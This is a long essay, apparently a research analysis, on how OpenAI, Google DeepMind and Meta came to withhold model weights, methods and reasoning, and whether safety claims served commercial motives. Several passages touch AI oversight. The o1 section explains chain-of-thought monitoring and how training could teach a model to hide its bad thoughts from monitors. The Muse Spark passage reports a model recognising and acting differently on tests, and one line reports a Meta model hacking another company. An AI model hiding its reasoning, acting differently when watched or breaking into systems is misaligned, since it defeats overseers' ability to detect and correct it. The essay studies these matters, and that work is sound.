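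These critics complained mainly about the missing methods and data. In 2019, researchers were angry that OpenAI was withholding GPT-2's weights, but by 2023 few of the critics quoted in the press demanded GPT-4's. Falcon contrasted OpenAI with Google, which kept some models private but, he said, always published papers that others could replicate. Researchers had evidently got used to companies keeping their weights private. GPT-2's staged release may have contributed to this, but so may three years of companies selling access to models through APIs.

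### The case for OpenAI

The best defense of OpenAI is that competition was itself a safety problem. In the system card, OpenAI described "acceleration risk", the danger that companies racing one another would lower their safety standards and build powerful AI sooner. Publishing full instructions for building GPT-4 would have let more companies join the race. On this argument, the size of the model and the amount of computation were worth hiding even though nobody could misuse them directly. OpenAI did not defend the omissions this way, but the argument follows from the concerns it described.

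OpenAI had also taken those concerns so seriously that it recruited forecasters with good track records to predict how its launch plans would affect the race. It gave acceleration as one reason for spending six months on safety work before the launch. In the same passage it cited its 2018 Charter, which warns of a competitive race "without time for adequate safety precautions", so the concern predates GPT-2.

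However, the forecasters predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, and OpenAI launched anyway. Its own analysis also found that GPT-4 would probably affect other countries mainly by increasing demand for competing products there. OpenAI kept its methods secret, which helped its business, but did not accept a further delay that would have cost it half a year of sales. Its concern about racing may have been sincere, but it did not override OpenAI's commercial interests here.

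Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, rejected the safety reason. They argued that OpenAI kept the design secret "because what they’ve built is replicable", not because of any existential risk to humanity. But the argument about racing also depends on rivals being able to copy GPT-4, since secrecy would otherwise be pointless. Their point shows that OpenAI had a commercial motive, but it doesn't rule out others.

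By July 2023, leaked details put GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion parameters, more than ten times the size of GPT-3, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023). If the leak was accurate, OpenAI had kept the model's size secret for about four months after the launch.

One prominent defender of OpenAI, Jess Whittlestone, told The Verge that the company had good reasons for not sharing more, although she had warned in 2019 that laboratories might cite misuse as an excuse to keep research to themselves. But she was also concerned about the concentration of power and said individual companies should not make these decisions alone.

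### o1's hidden reasoning

OpenAI released an early version of o1 on 12 September 2024. The company had trained the model to write a "chain of thought", a long passage of intermediate reasoning, before answering, where it could break a problem into steps, identify mistakes and try another approach. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematical Olympiad, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on its first attempt, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model.

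OpenAI showed the full chain of thought for a few sample problems, but ChatGPT users saw only a summary written by a model. Willison (2024) complained in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that developers who used o1 through the API had to pay for reasoning text they could not see. Jackson (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* that OpenAI also threatened to ban users who tried to trick o1 into revealing its reasoning. This was a new kind of withholding, because OpenAI was hiding part of what the model produced for paying customers.

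In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI wrote that it had weighed several factors, "including user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue" chain-of-thought monitoring. This time it explained the safety reason in detail.

1. If the chain of thought honestly reflects how the model reaches its answers, OpenAI can read it for warning signs, such as a plan to manipulate the user.
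2. This works only if the model writes freely. OpenAI therefore could not train it to keep the chain of thought polite or within company policy.
3. An untrained chain of thought may contain unsafe material, which OpenAI did not want users to see.

The essay *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* gives another reason for hiding the model's reasoning. If users could read it, OpenAI would be under pressure to make it presentable, and training for that could teach the model to leave out its bad thoughts, so monitors could no longer find them.

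OpenAI did not explain what it meant by competitive advantage. Willison took it to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals to train their own models on o1's reasoning. This method, known as distillation, lets a company copy some of a model's ability without its weights. OpenAI probably had the same worry in 2020, when it showed GPT-3's users only the five most likely next words.

OpenAI gave a stronger safety reason for o1 than for GPT-4, because it explained how hiding the chain of thought would help it monitor the model. But monitoring requires only that OpenAI not train the chain of thought to look acceptable. OpenAI could have left it untrained and still shown it to developers who agreed to see unfiltered output. The fear of distillation better explains why OpenAI hid it from those developers too.

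### What changed after DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model that showed users its full chain of thought, and it became very popular. On 31 January, Sam Altman told Reddit users that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’*, 2025).

Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, also answered questions on Reddit about the hidden reasoning. He wrote that showing all of it "leads to competitive distillation", but that users wanted to see it and OpenAI would find a balance. Within days, OpenAI began showing more detailed reasoning for o3-mini, a newer model, to free and paying users.

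OpenAI kept the raw text hidden because it was hard to understand, a representative told Jackson. The company also called it hard to understand in a press statement quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*. OpenAI now simplified the reasoning, removed anything unsafe and translated it into the user's language. Some users were unhappy with the change, and others accused OpenAI of copying DeepSeek.

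In March, Altman told Stratechery that R1 had gone viral because DeepSeek offered a leading model for free and showed the chain of thought, which he called "sort of transfixing", rather than because of the model's ability. He said OpenAI had "good reasons" for hiding its own model's reasoning, but that doing so had left room "for somebody else to have a viral moment". He called the episode a good wake-up call and said it had changed his mind about what to offer free users.

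Altman was describing a commercial drawback of secrecy that neither explanation emphasizes. By hiding its reasoning text from rivals, OpenAI had also hidden a feature that people enjoyed. Competition therefore gave OpenAI reason both to hide the raw text, so that rivals could not train on it, and to show users enough to keep them from switching to DeepSeek.

### Did the safety reason make a difference?

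Both cases fit the third step of the normalization claim, since OpenAI cited safety as a reason to withhold information when doing so also served its business. Like the launch of the GPT-3 API, they fit the fourth and fifth steps poorly. OpenAI again openly gave a commercial reason, and its chief scientist said publicly that for GPT-4 this reason mattered more than safety.

The timing also supports the market explanation. OpenAI published the GPT-4 report less than four months after launching ChatGPT. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* reported that Google was tightening its own rules on publishing research during that period. According to Altman, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 around August 2022, so it may have decided to withhold the details before ChatGPT existed. But even then, it had rivals and a product to protect. Neither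 OpenAI in its written explanations nor Sutskever in his two interviews attributed these decisions to GPT-2.

The safety reason could still have mattered if it softened criticism, persuaded OpenAI's staff, or was true and separate from the commercial reason.

There is little sign that citing safety alongside competition softened criticism. Whittlestone accepted OpenAI's reasons, but Schmidt argued that secrecy was itself unsafe, and Riedl dismissed the explanation. Falcon and Magdy were willing to accept secrecy from a business for commercial reasons, but were annoyed that this one called itself open. This suggests that OpenAI had more to lose by citing only competition than an ordinary company did, because safety was the one reason that fit its founding mission. But these were mostly researchers reacting within days of the launch, and policymakers may have found the safety reason more convincing.

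There is less evidence about OpenAI's staff. Altman said on Reddit that OpenAI needed a different open-source strategy, but added, "Not everyone at OpenAI shares this view", according to *Sam Altman* (2025), a blog's copy of a news report. Some of his colleagues evidently preferred to keep the company's models closed, but he did not say whether they feared misuse or competition. Sutskever probably believed the safety argument, since he had made it privately seven years earlier, but that does not show that other employees would have objected to a purely commercial reason. Internal messages from early 2023 could settle the question if they become public.

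The safety reason is more credible as a separate motive for o1 than for GPT-4. Sutskever described safety as mainly a concern for the future in GPT-4's case, and competition alone would have explained the omissions. With o1, a company with no competitors would still want to monitor its model's reasoning and might still hide the raw text from the public. OpenAI also went on to use this kind of monitoring. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists it among the company's layers of defense, alongside safety training and behavioral testing.

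DeepSeek's success shows that competition determined how much of its models' reasoning OpenAI let users see. Showing unfiltered reasoning was no safer in February 2025 than in September 2024, but by then DeepSeek, a popular rival, was doing it. OpenAI gave users a fuller account of its models' reasoning. It still hid the raw text, which protected both its ability to monitor the models and its lead over competitors.

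## Google and DeepMind, 2020 to 2026: from caution to commercial rules

Before ChatGPT, Google kept its own chatbot, LaMDA, from the public, mainly citing safety. In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT came out, Google began to hold back research papers too, and its head of AI told staff that the reason was competition. Google's laboratory DeepMind, which merged with Google Brain that year, later adopted its own strict publication rules.

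### LaMDA

LaMDA was the successor to Meena, a chatbot that Google described in 2020 but did not release. Daniel De Freitas, an engineer, had started Meena as a side project. Noam Shazeer, who had helped develop the Transformer, joined him, and their team rebuilt the chatbot with more data and computing power. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that executives repeatedly turned down the pair's requests to give outside researchers access, to build the chatbot into Google Assistant and, later, to offer a public demonstration.

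In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented two prerecorded conversations in which LaMDA answered as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper airplane. Google also let the novelist Robin Sloan and several other authors test a writing assistant derived from LaMDA, but the public could not use it.

Google withheld its LaMDA model but published its methods. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) reports that the largest version had 137 billion parameters and was trained on 1.56 trillion words, using 1,024 of Google's chips for about 58 days. OpenAI left out this kind of detail when it described GPT-4 fourteen months later.

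People at Google have given several reasons for keeping the chatbots private.

| Reason | Who gave it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Meena did not meet Google's principles on safety and fairness | Google's leadership, according to a former product manager | About 2020 |
| Letting people mass-produce content without controls would be irresponsible | Zoubin Ghahramani, vice president of research | November 2022 |
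| "Reputational risk" | Jeff Dean, head of AI | December 2022 |
| Risk to Google's reputation and its search advertising | Current and former employees | March 2023 |
| Safety | Sundar Pichai | April 2026 |

Ghahramani's statement is the best evidence that Google's caution was sincere. *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that he made it four weeks before ChatGPT launched, when Google did not yet have to explain why it had fallen behind. Just after the launch, when an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity, Dean replied that it had to act "more conservatively than a small startup", according to Entrepreneur. Pichai's account, in Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026), is the weakest evidence, because by then safety was a flattering explanation for coming second.

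The safety concern had substance. Thoppilan and colleagues found that making LaMDA larger improved its conversation much more than its safety and factual accuracy. Further training helped, but the model still fell short of human performance on both. After Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine in February 2023, users soon reported false and disturbing replies, and Microsoft had to limit the length of chats.

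Google also had reasons to fear embarrassment. Some employees worried about a repeat of Tay, the chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016. In 2022, Google fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had claimed that LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine said the company had considered releasing a version of LaMDA that May but dropped the idea when his claim caused controversy internally.

Google had more to lose than OpenAI because of its search business. Its parent company, Alphabet, took in nearly $283 billion in 2022, most of it from search advertising. Dexter Thillien, a technology analyst, told O'Brien that a wrong answer is "not great for a search engine". A chatbot that condensed many websites into one paragraph would also send those sites fewer readers, which could worsen Google's disputes with news publishers.

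These reasons are hard to separate, because a single false or offensive reply could hurt a user, embarrass Google and reduce trust in its search results. Google's response to ChatGPT reveals more about them. In February 2023 it announced Bard, a chatbot based partly on De Freitas and Shazeer's work, and said that with so much excitement about the technology, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. The preview contained factual errors, so Google had evidently not solved the accuracy problem. Google now had more to lose by waiting, and it accepted more risk. The risk to its reputation had probably also fallen, since millions of people had seen a chatbot make mistakes.

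Competition ended the withholding in this case, but Google offered Bard as a hosted service and kept the weights. After ChatGPT, Google let people use more of its models and planned to tell them less about how it built them. A company that sells access to its models has commercial reasons to do both, so this case can still fit the market explanation.

The only direct reference to GPT-2 in the accounts of Google's decisions is in the LaMDA story. According to 9to5Google's *Google has looked at integrating LaMDA into Assistant since 2020* (2023), the Meena team wanted to release its chatbot in a limited way, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, and Google's leadership refused. The leadership cited principles that Google had adopted in 2018 after employees protested against its work on a military drone project. The comparison with GPT-2 may be the reporters' own, but if the team made it, the team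 was using the staged release as an argument for sharing more.

Despite the safety justification, the two chief developers left Google in late 2021 to found a chatbot company, Character. Pichai had personally asked them to stay but had not promised a release. The developers were frustrated that they could not launch a product, which is different from being unable to publish.

### The rule of February 2023

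Jeff Dean had run Google's AI research department like a university, and it had published nearly 500 papers since 2019. At a quarterly meeting in February 2023, Dean told the researchers that Google would now share papers only after it had turned the work into products, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. He said OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading Google's papers.

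Dean's complaint was easy to understand, since the Transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, came from a Google paper. The new rule delayed papers instead of banning them, but the delay had no fixed length, so a finding that never became a product might never be published.

The reported reason was commercial. Dean gave it to researchers, who were the people most likely to object because they stood to lose credit for their work. Google could also have cited safety. In April, Pichai warned on *60 Minutes* that AI could "cause a lot of harm" on a societal scale. If companies needed a safety justification to make secrecy acceptable to their staff, we would expect Dean to have used it at that meeting. He reportedly relied on competition instead, which counts against the fourth and fifth steps of the normalization claim.

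This account comes from two anonymous people who knew about the meeting, and they may not have repeated everything Dean said. Dean was also speaking privately, and managers may admit to employees what they would rather not tell legislators. The episode is therefore better evidence of Google's motive than of how the public would have received it.

Some outsiders approved of secrecy on safety grounds. *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, praised DeepMind for avoiding hype. Its author suspected that DeepMind was also leaving research unpublished and applauded that too, because published advances could feed an arms race that might kill everyone. The author was guessing at DeepMind's practices and motives, but the post shows that a laboratory could earn goodwill from people worried about AI by publishing less, even if it never cited safety as the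 reason.

### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 shows how secrecy for openly commercial reasons could harm a laboratory. The program predicts the shapes of proteins and how they fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company, and they published a paper about it in *Nature* on 8 May 2024.

Scientists had been able to download the code and weights of AlphaFold 2. For AlphaFold 3, DeepMind withheld both and offered a website for noncommercial use. A scientist could request ten predictions a day, later twenty, and could choose only from a fixed list of small molecules. Scientists therefore could not use the website to test the program on a newly invented drug, although one of the paper's main claims was that it could predict how drugs bind to proteins.

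DeepMind gave a commercial reason for limiting access to AlphaFold 3. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024), Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of AI for science, told *Nature* that the company had to balance access for scientists against "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery".

The biosecurity reason came from *Nature*. Its editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch that decisions about sharing code take account of several factors, including "the potential implications for biosecurity" (*Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, 2024). DeepMind did not adopt this defense. John Jumper, one of the paper's senior authors, reportedly told the press that the developers had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the marginal biosecurity risks. *Why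 AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion piece from ASBMB, a society of biochemists, also distinguished Skipper's suggestion from what DeepMind had said.

The editor of a leading scientific journal had raised the danger of biological weapons, a more serious threat than GPT-2's fake news. That warning would have given a company a strong safety excuse if it wanted one. DeepMind did not use it, perhaps because it wanted everyone to use the website and did not want to call its own program dangerous. But in 2020 OpenAI had promoted access to GPT-3 while warning of its risks, arguing that hosted access was safer than publishing the weights.

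Ten scientists wrote a letter of protest to *Nature*. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper for the journal and repeatedly asked for the code without receiving it. In *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues complained that the published pseudocode, an outline of the program in near-ordinary language, would take months to turn into working software. Even then, scientists could not be sure their version matched the original.

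After more than 500 people had signed the letter, DeepMind and Isomorphic promised to release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. The letter had over 650 signatures by 16 May and more than 1,000 by the end of the month, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*.

DeepMind released the code and weights for AlphaFold 3 on 11 November 2024. On 27 November, *Nature* added an *Addendum* to the paper saying that the code for running the model was now available. Anyone could download that code for noncommercial use, but only scientists with an academic affiliation could get the weights, on request, according to a *Nature* report quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*.

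The protest therefore changed what DeepMind withheld. It is the clearest case at Google that supports the idea that a commercial justification can have consequences for the company that gives it. Those consequences were limited, however, because DeepMind gave academics what they had asked for and still kept the model from the drug companies that compete with Isomorphic. Other scientists also lost time because of the delay. By November several groups, including Mohammed AlQuraishi's at Columbia University, had built or were building their own versions, as BiopharmaTrend's *AlphaFold3 Goes Open Source* describes.

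Citing biosecurity probably would not have spared DeepMind the protest. Hundreds more people signed after Skipper mentioned it, and their main complaint, that nobody could check the results, applied whatever the reason for secrecy. Wankowicz and colleagues accepted that companies have a right to profit from their inventions. They wrote that DeepMind's level of disclosure would have been appropriate for an announcement on a company website, but they objected to a scientific journal approving that level of disclosure. William Falcon had made much the same complaint about the GPT-4 report a year earlier.

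### DeepMind's rules of 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They said the aim was to protect the company's lead in AI.

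DeepMind could now hold back "strategic" papers about generative AI for six months. Researchers also had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher, quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now."

The embargo resembles Dean's rule and has the same commercial logic. DeepMind also reportedly withheld some findings because they were embarrassing. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others. This kind of secrecy mainly protects sales rather than useful techniques, and it can make AI less safe if customers do not learn about a model's weaknesses.

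The Financial Times's sources also said that DeepMind had blocked a paper about a vulnerability in ChatGPT. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says DeepMind wanted to avoid appearing hostile to a competitor. According to Joshua Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides*, a blog post about the report, DeepMind responded by citing "responsible disclosure", the computer security practice of telling a company about a flaw privately and giving it time to fix the problem before publishing.

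DeepMind's appeal to responsible disclosure was the only safety justification in the episode. It fits the accusation poorly, because responsible disclosure is a reason to delay a paper, and the sources said that DeepMind had blocked one. Security researchers developed the practice long before GPT-2, and OpenAI itself cited computer security in 2019 as a field with rules about what to publish. Any resemblance between DeepMind's answer and OpenAI's early policy could therefore come from computer security, which both companies knew about.

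DeepMind defended its rules more generally by saying it remained committed to publishing and still produced hundreds of papers a year. It said the new process told researchers early which work they could publish, so they did not waste effort. It also acknowledged that its policy had changed, which ITdaily traces to the 2023 merger with Google Brain. The accusation could still be true, because a laboratory can publish hundreds of papers and hold back the few that would help a rival most.

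### Researchers who left

DeepMind's rules drove some researchers away. Apple had also found that secrecy made it harder to keep researchers, before it began publishing in 2016. Nicholas Carlini, who studies how to attack and defend AI models, announced on 5 March 2025 that he was leaving DeepMind after seven years to join its rival Anthropic. In *Career Update* (2025), he wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder and that he had managed to publish only by pushing ahead regardless of the rules. One of the Financial Times's anonymous sources called being unable to publish a "career killer".

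Carlini wrote that Anthropic did not publish its work on training the best models and designing products, and he accepted this. But he saw safety as a reason to publish research on security flaws, because everyone needs safe AI and nobody yet knows how to build it. He moved to Anthropic expecting it to keep safety research out of commercial competition.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports broader figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio was about two to one. DeepMind's share of hiring in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26. Of the 29 people named as authors on the AlphaFold 2 paper,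 13 had left.

Several senior people left in the summer of 2026. Jumper went to Anthropic in June. Shazeer, who had returned to Google and was helping to lead its Gemini models, went to OpenAI. Dean, who had announced the 2023 rule, left in August to start a company.

Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, noted that hiring and retention worsened as DeepMind tightened its publication rules, but any of several other changes in those years could have made people leave even if the laboratory had let them publish everything. Current and former employees told Nolan that rivals were offering large sums of cash, that morale was sinking, and that OpenAI and Anthropic could offer shares before going public. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) adds that one Gemini model had missed three release deadlines and that employees were fighting the company over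 defense contracts.

The figures cannot separate these causes because Zeki compiled them from public information, which shows where people work but not why they moved. The published ratios for DeepMind also cover only the start and end of a three-year period, so they do not show whether departures sped up after a particular rule. Quarterly figures would help, especially if they compared groups that faced the embargo with groups that did not.

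DeepMind lost ground in language models, the field most affected by the embargo, and gained ground in robotics and machine learning for science. This pattern fits the idea that the rules mattered, but rivals were also competing hardest for people who worked on language models.

Secrecy probably caused some departures from DeepMind, but money and DeepMind's position in the AI race are more likely to explain most of them. Over the previous year, 25 percent of those who left joined Anthropic and 14 percent joined OpenAI, and both companies keep much of their own research secret. A researcher who mainly wanted to publish would have had better options, such as a university.

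### How much of this traces to GPT-2

Google's publication rules closely fit the market explanation. Google adopted them within months of ChatGPT's release, the people who described them cited competition, and Google kept them even though some researchers left and others complained. LaMDA fits the third step of the normalization claim because Google gave a safety reason for a decision that also protected its search business. But Google took that reason from its own principles, which predate GPT-2.

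DeepMind did not need OpenAI's example either. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had argued against open-sourcing AI on safety grounds in 2016, and DeepMind could have used that argument to defend the embargo. But the scientists who spoke to the Financial Times described the embargo as an effort to stay ahead of rivals.

GPT-2 could still have influenced Google indirectly, by making secrecy more common elsewhere. In 2016, researchers put off by Apple's secrecy could go to Facebook instead. By 2025, a researcher who disliked DeepMind's embargo had fewer open laboratories to choose from, at least among those building the largest models. Each company that becomes secretive makes it easier for the next one to do the same without losing researchers, and OpenAI became secretive before Google did. But OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-3 and GPT-4 was largely commercial, so most of the pressure it put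 on Google was commercial as well.

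## Meta and Alibaba: open developers that closed their best models

While OpenAI and Google were becoming more secretive in 2023, Meta was giving its language models away. It faced the same competition after ChatGPT, so competition does not always lead to secrecy. But in July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, warned that safety would require the company to be more careful about what it published, and in April 2026 Meta launched a new model without releasing the weights. By October it was publishing weights again, but not those of its best model. The Chinese company Alibaba has also published many models while withholding the weights of its flagships.

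### Why openness suited Meta

Meta launched its Llama models in February 2023 and released a second generation, Llama 2, for research and commercial use later that year. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reported that training the models had taken 3.3 million hours of chip time, and noted that other companies would not have to pay for that training again because Meta was publishing the results.

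Meta could release Llama openly because it made its money from advertising. In 2024 Zuckerberg said that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" as it would for companies that sell access to closed models (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). Openness also gave Meta influence over the rest of the industry, because outside developers could download and modify Llama, though rivals earned more by selling access (Nolan, 2026, *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*).

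Meta was also behind. The largest Llama 2 model scored 68.9 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 86.4 percent for GPT-4. The gap was wider on a programming test, where Llama 2 scored 29.9 percent and GPT-4 scored 67 percent. A company in this position loses little by publishing its weights, because customers who want the best model will pay the leader anyway.

Under the market explanation, secrecy should come mainly from companies that sell access to their models. Meta's openness in 2023 fits this explanation because Meta, unlike OpenAI, was not selling access. If the explanation is right, Meta should have become more secretive once it caught up with the leaders or began to sell access itself.

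### Meta's answer to the safety justification

Touvron and colleagues cited safety as a reason to release models rather than withhold them. They argued that companies such as OpenAI and Google tuned their chatbots in ways that outsiders could not see or easily reproduce, which held back AI safety research. If Meta published its models and described its tuning methods, they wrote, academics, policymakers and other companies could look for dangers and help fix them, and this collaboration would "make these models better and safer."

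They cited a 2019 paper by Rowan Zellers and others in support of open releases. This was most likely the paper on Grover, a fake news generator whose makers had argued during the GPT-2 controversy that defenders needed access to such models. If so, the GPT-2 debate gave later developers an argument for openness as well as one for secrecy.

Meta's argument is stronger for flaws such as bias and frequent falsehoods than for deliberate misuse. Outsiders can discover these flaws, and the developer can improve the next version. Misuse is harder to deal with because Meta cannot take back weights that people have downloaded. Touvron and colleagues had trained the chat version of Llama 2 to avoid subjects such as bioterrorism and cybercrime, but Meta also published the base version, which had not had this training, so a malicious user could start with that. Touvron and colleagues' advice to be particularly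 cautious with the base version would not have deterred anyone who meant harm.

Meta published Llama 2 models with 7 billion, 13 billion and 70 billion parameters but delayed a 34-billion-parameter version, saying it had not had enough time for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior. This safety reason was probably sincere, because the delayed model scored between the 13-billion and 70-billion versions on most tests, so withholding it protected nothing of commercial value.

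Meta explained this delay in a one-sentence footnote, whereas in 2019 OpenAI had needed a blog post, a long report and months of argument to justify delaying GPT-2. By 2023 even the best-known defender of open models could treat unfinished safety testing as an ordinary reason to withhold weights. This supports the second step of the normalization claim, that possible harm became an accepted reason for withholding a model, although few people had reason to complain because they could download a more capable version.

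In a 2024 blog post, Zuckerberg argued that open-source AI would keep power from concentrating in a few companies and help people deploy the technology "more evenly and safely across society." But he also said on a podcast that year that it might not be safe to open-source AI if its capabilities changed significantly.

### The reversal

Over the next two years Meta rebuilt its AI operation and changed its policy on weights twice.

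| Date | Models | Business and public statements |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Publishes Llama 4 | |
| June 2025 | | Buys 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and hires its chief executive, Alexandr Wang |
| July 2025 | | Zuckerberg calls for care about what to open-source |
| April 2026 | Launches Muse Spark, withholds the weights | |
| August 2026 | Publishes Muse Glimmer | Zuckerberg says Meta will resume open releases |
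| 12 October 2026 | Launches Muse Wonder, withholds the weights | |
| 15 October 2026 | Publishes Muse Spark Open | Wang explains why Meta generally keeps its best models closed |

Critics panned Llama 4, and Meta later admitted that it had obtained some of the model's published test scores with specially tuned versions that it never released. Meta then paid $14.3 billion for its stake in Scale AI, put Alexandr Wang in charge of a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs, reportedly offered some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and committed hundreds of billions to computing infrastructure (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*).

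On 30 July 2025, soon after this hiring spree began, Zuckerberg published a short letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was now in sight and would "raise novel safety concerns." He added that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source." He did not name a model, a test result or a particular misuse. His closest approach to evidence was a remark that Meta had begun to see "glimpses" of its AI systems slowly improving themselves.

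Like Sutskever in his 2016 email, Zuckerberg was worried about future superhuman systems rather than a model his company had already built.

Reporters looked for a commercial reason as well as the safety one. In a report the next day, Nolan also set out the business case against openness.

Meta released Muse Spark, the new unit's first model, on 8 April 2026. In Meta's own tests, it was competitive with leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but did not beat them overall. Meta put it in its AI assistant and offered selected partners a "private preview" through an API. Kahn called this even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, since anyone could buy access to those. Meta said it hoped to open-source future versions.

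Meta also published mixed safety results for Muse Spark. On one test, the model refused 98 percent of requests that might have helped someone develop a biological weapon. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark recognized tests as tests more often than any other model Apollo had observed. Meta found early evidence that this affected the model's behavior on a few tests, but concluded that it was "not a blocking concern for release."

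These results are weak evidence on whether Meta could safely have published the weights. A high refusal rate is reassuring when a company hosts a model, but someone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. To judge an open release, Meta would also need to know how much the model could help with a weapon once it stopped refusing.

### Glimmer and the argument about China

Meta returned to open releases on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop. It had trained them by distillation, using Muse Spark as the teacher. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta released the 30-billion-parameter version under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license.

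The same day, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. He argued that people are safest when many of them have powerful AI, because they can then check one another. In his example, one person with an AI that was superhuman at hacking could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they could find and fix the weaknesses first. He applied the same reasoning to companies and governments.

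This argument depends on defense keeping up with attack. It is more convincing for software, where a defender can repair a flaw once someone finds it, than for biological weapons, where a defense may require a new vaccine. Zuckerberg recognized the difference and proposed tighter control of dangerous materials and faster approval of medicines. But he noted that bad actors had been able to make harmful compounds for decades and had rarely done so. He was now prepared to wait until harmful examples emerged before changing Meta's strategy, whereas in July 2025 he had been cautious about dangers that had not yet appeared.

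Zuckerberg's other main argument concerned China. He wrote that open models would account for a large share of the world's AI use, and that the United States and its allies should supply them so that the leading systems reflected democratic values. He asked Washington to remove obstacles for American developers, including limits on the data they could use for training, and did not want it to restrict foreign open models.

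Chinese companies had a large lead in open models. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) estimates that without two American models released or announced that October, Chinese companies would have had more than 20 open models better than the best Western one. Lambert also finds that people adopt Western open models much more readily than Chinese ones of similar size and ability. Meta therefore had a commercial opportunity as well as a patriotic argument, since its main American rivals kept their best models closed. Nolan adds that Meta wanted to regain momentum, reassure investors and win political support.

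Meta also announced these plans to give away more powerful AI at an awkward moment. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) notes that the essay appeared days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company. If safety incidents had been driving Meta's policy on weights, this one should have made the company more cautious.

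### What Meta still kept closed

In August, Meta promised to publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks" (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). But when it launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

In October Meta released two models three days apart. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced the first, Muse Wonder, as part of the company's most capable series. Customers could use it through Meta's API and its programming tool, Muse Code, but could not download it. Meta published the weights of the second, Muse Spark Open, a less advanced model with 816 billion parameters.

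Wang told reporters that Meta generally does not open-source its most powerful models, for reasons of both safety and capability. He added that the company intended to keep publishing good models over time, according to Yicai's *Meta发布开放AI模型，但将其最强技术保持闭源* (2026). "Capability" could mean that the best models are more dangerous or that they are too valuable to give away. Like OpenAI with GPT-4, Meta gave two reasons without explaining how much each mattered.

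In August, Zuckerberg had called AI probably the most competitive industry in history. He said rivals copy innovations within months, so "maintaining even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable." He was arguing against rules that would slow down American companies, but the same reasoning explains why a company would keep its newest model closed and publish an older one, which has already lost much of its advantage.

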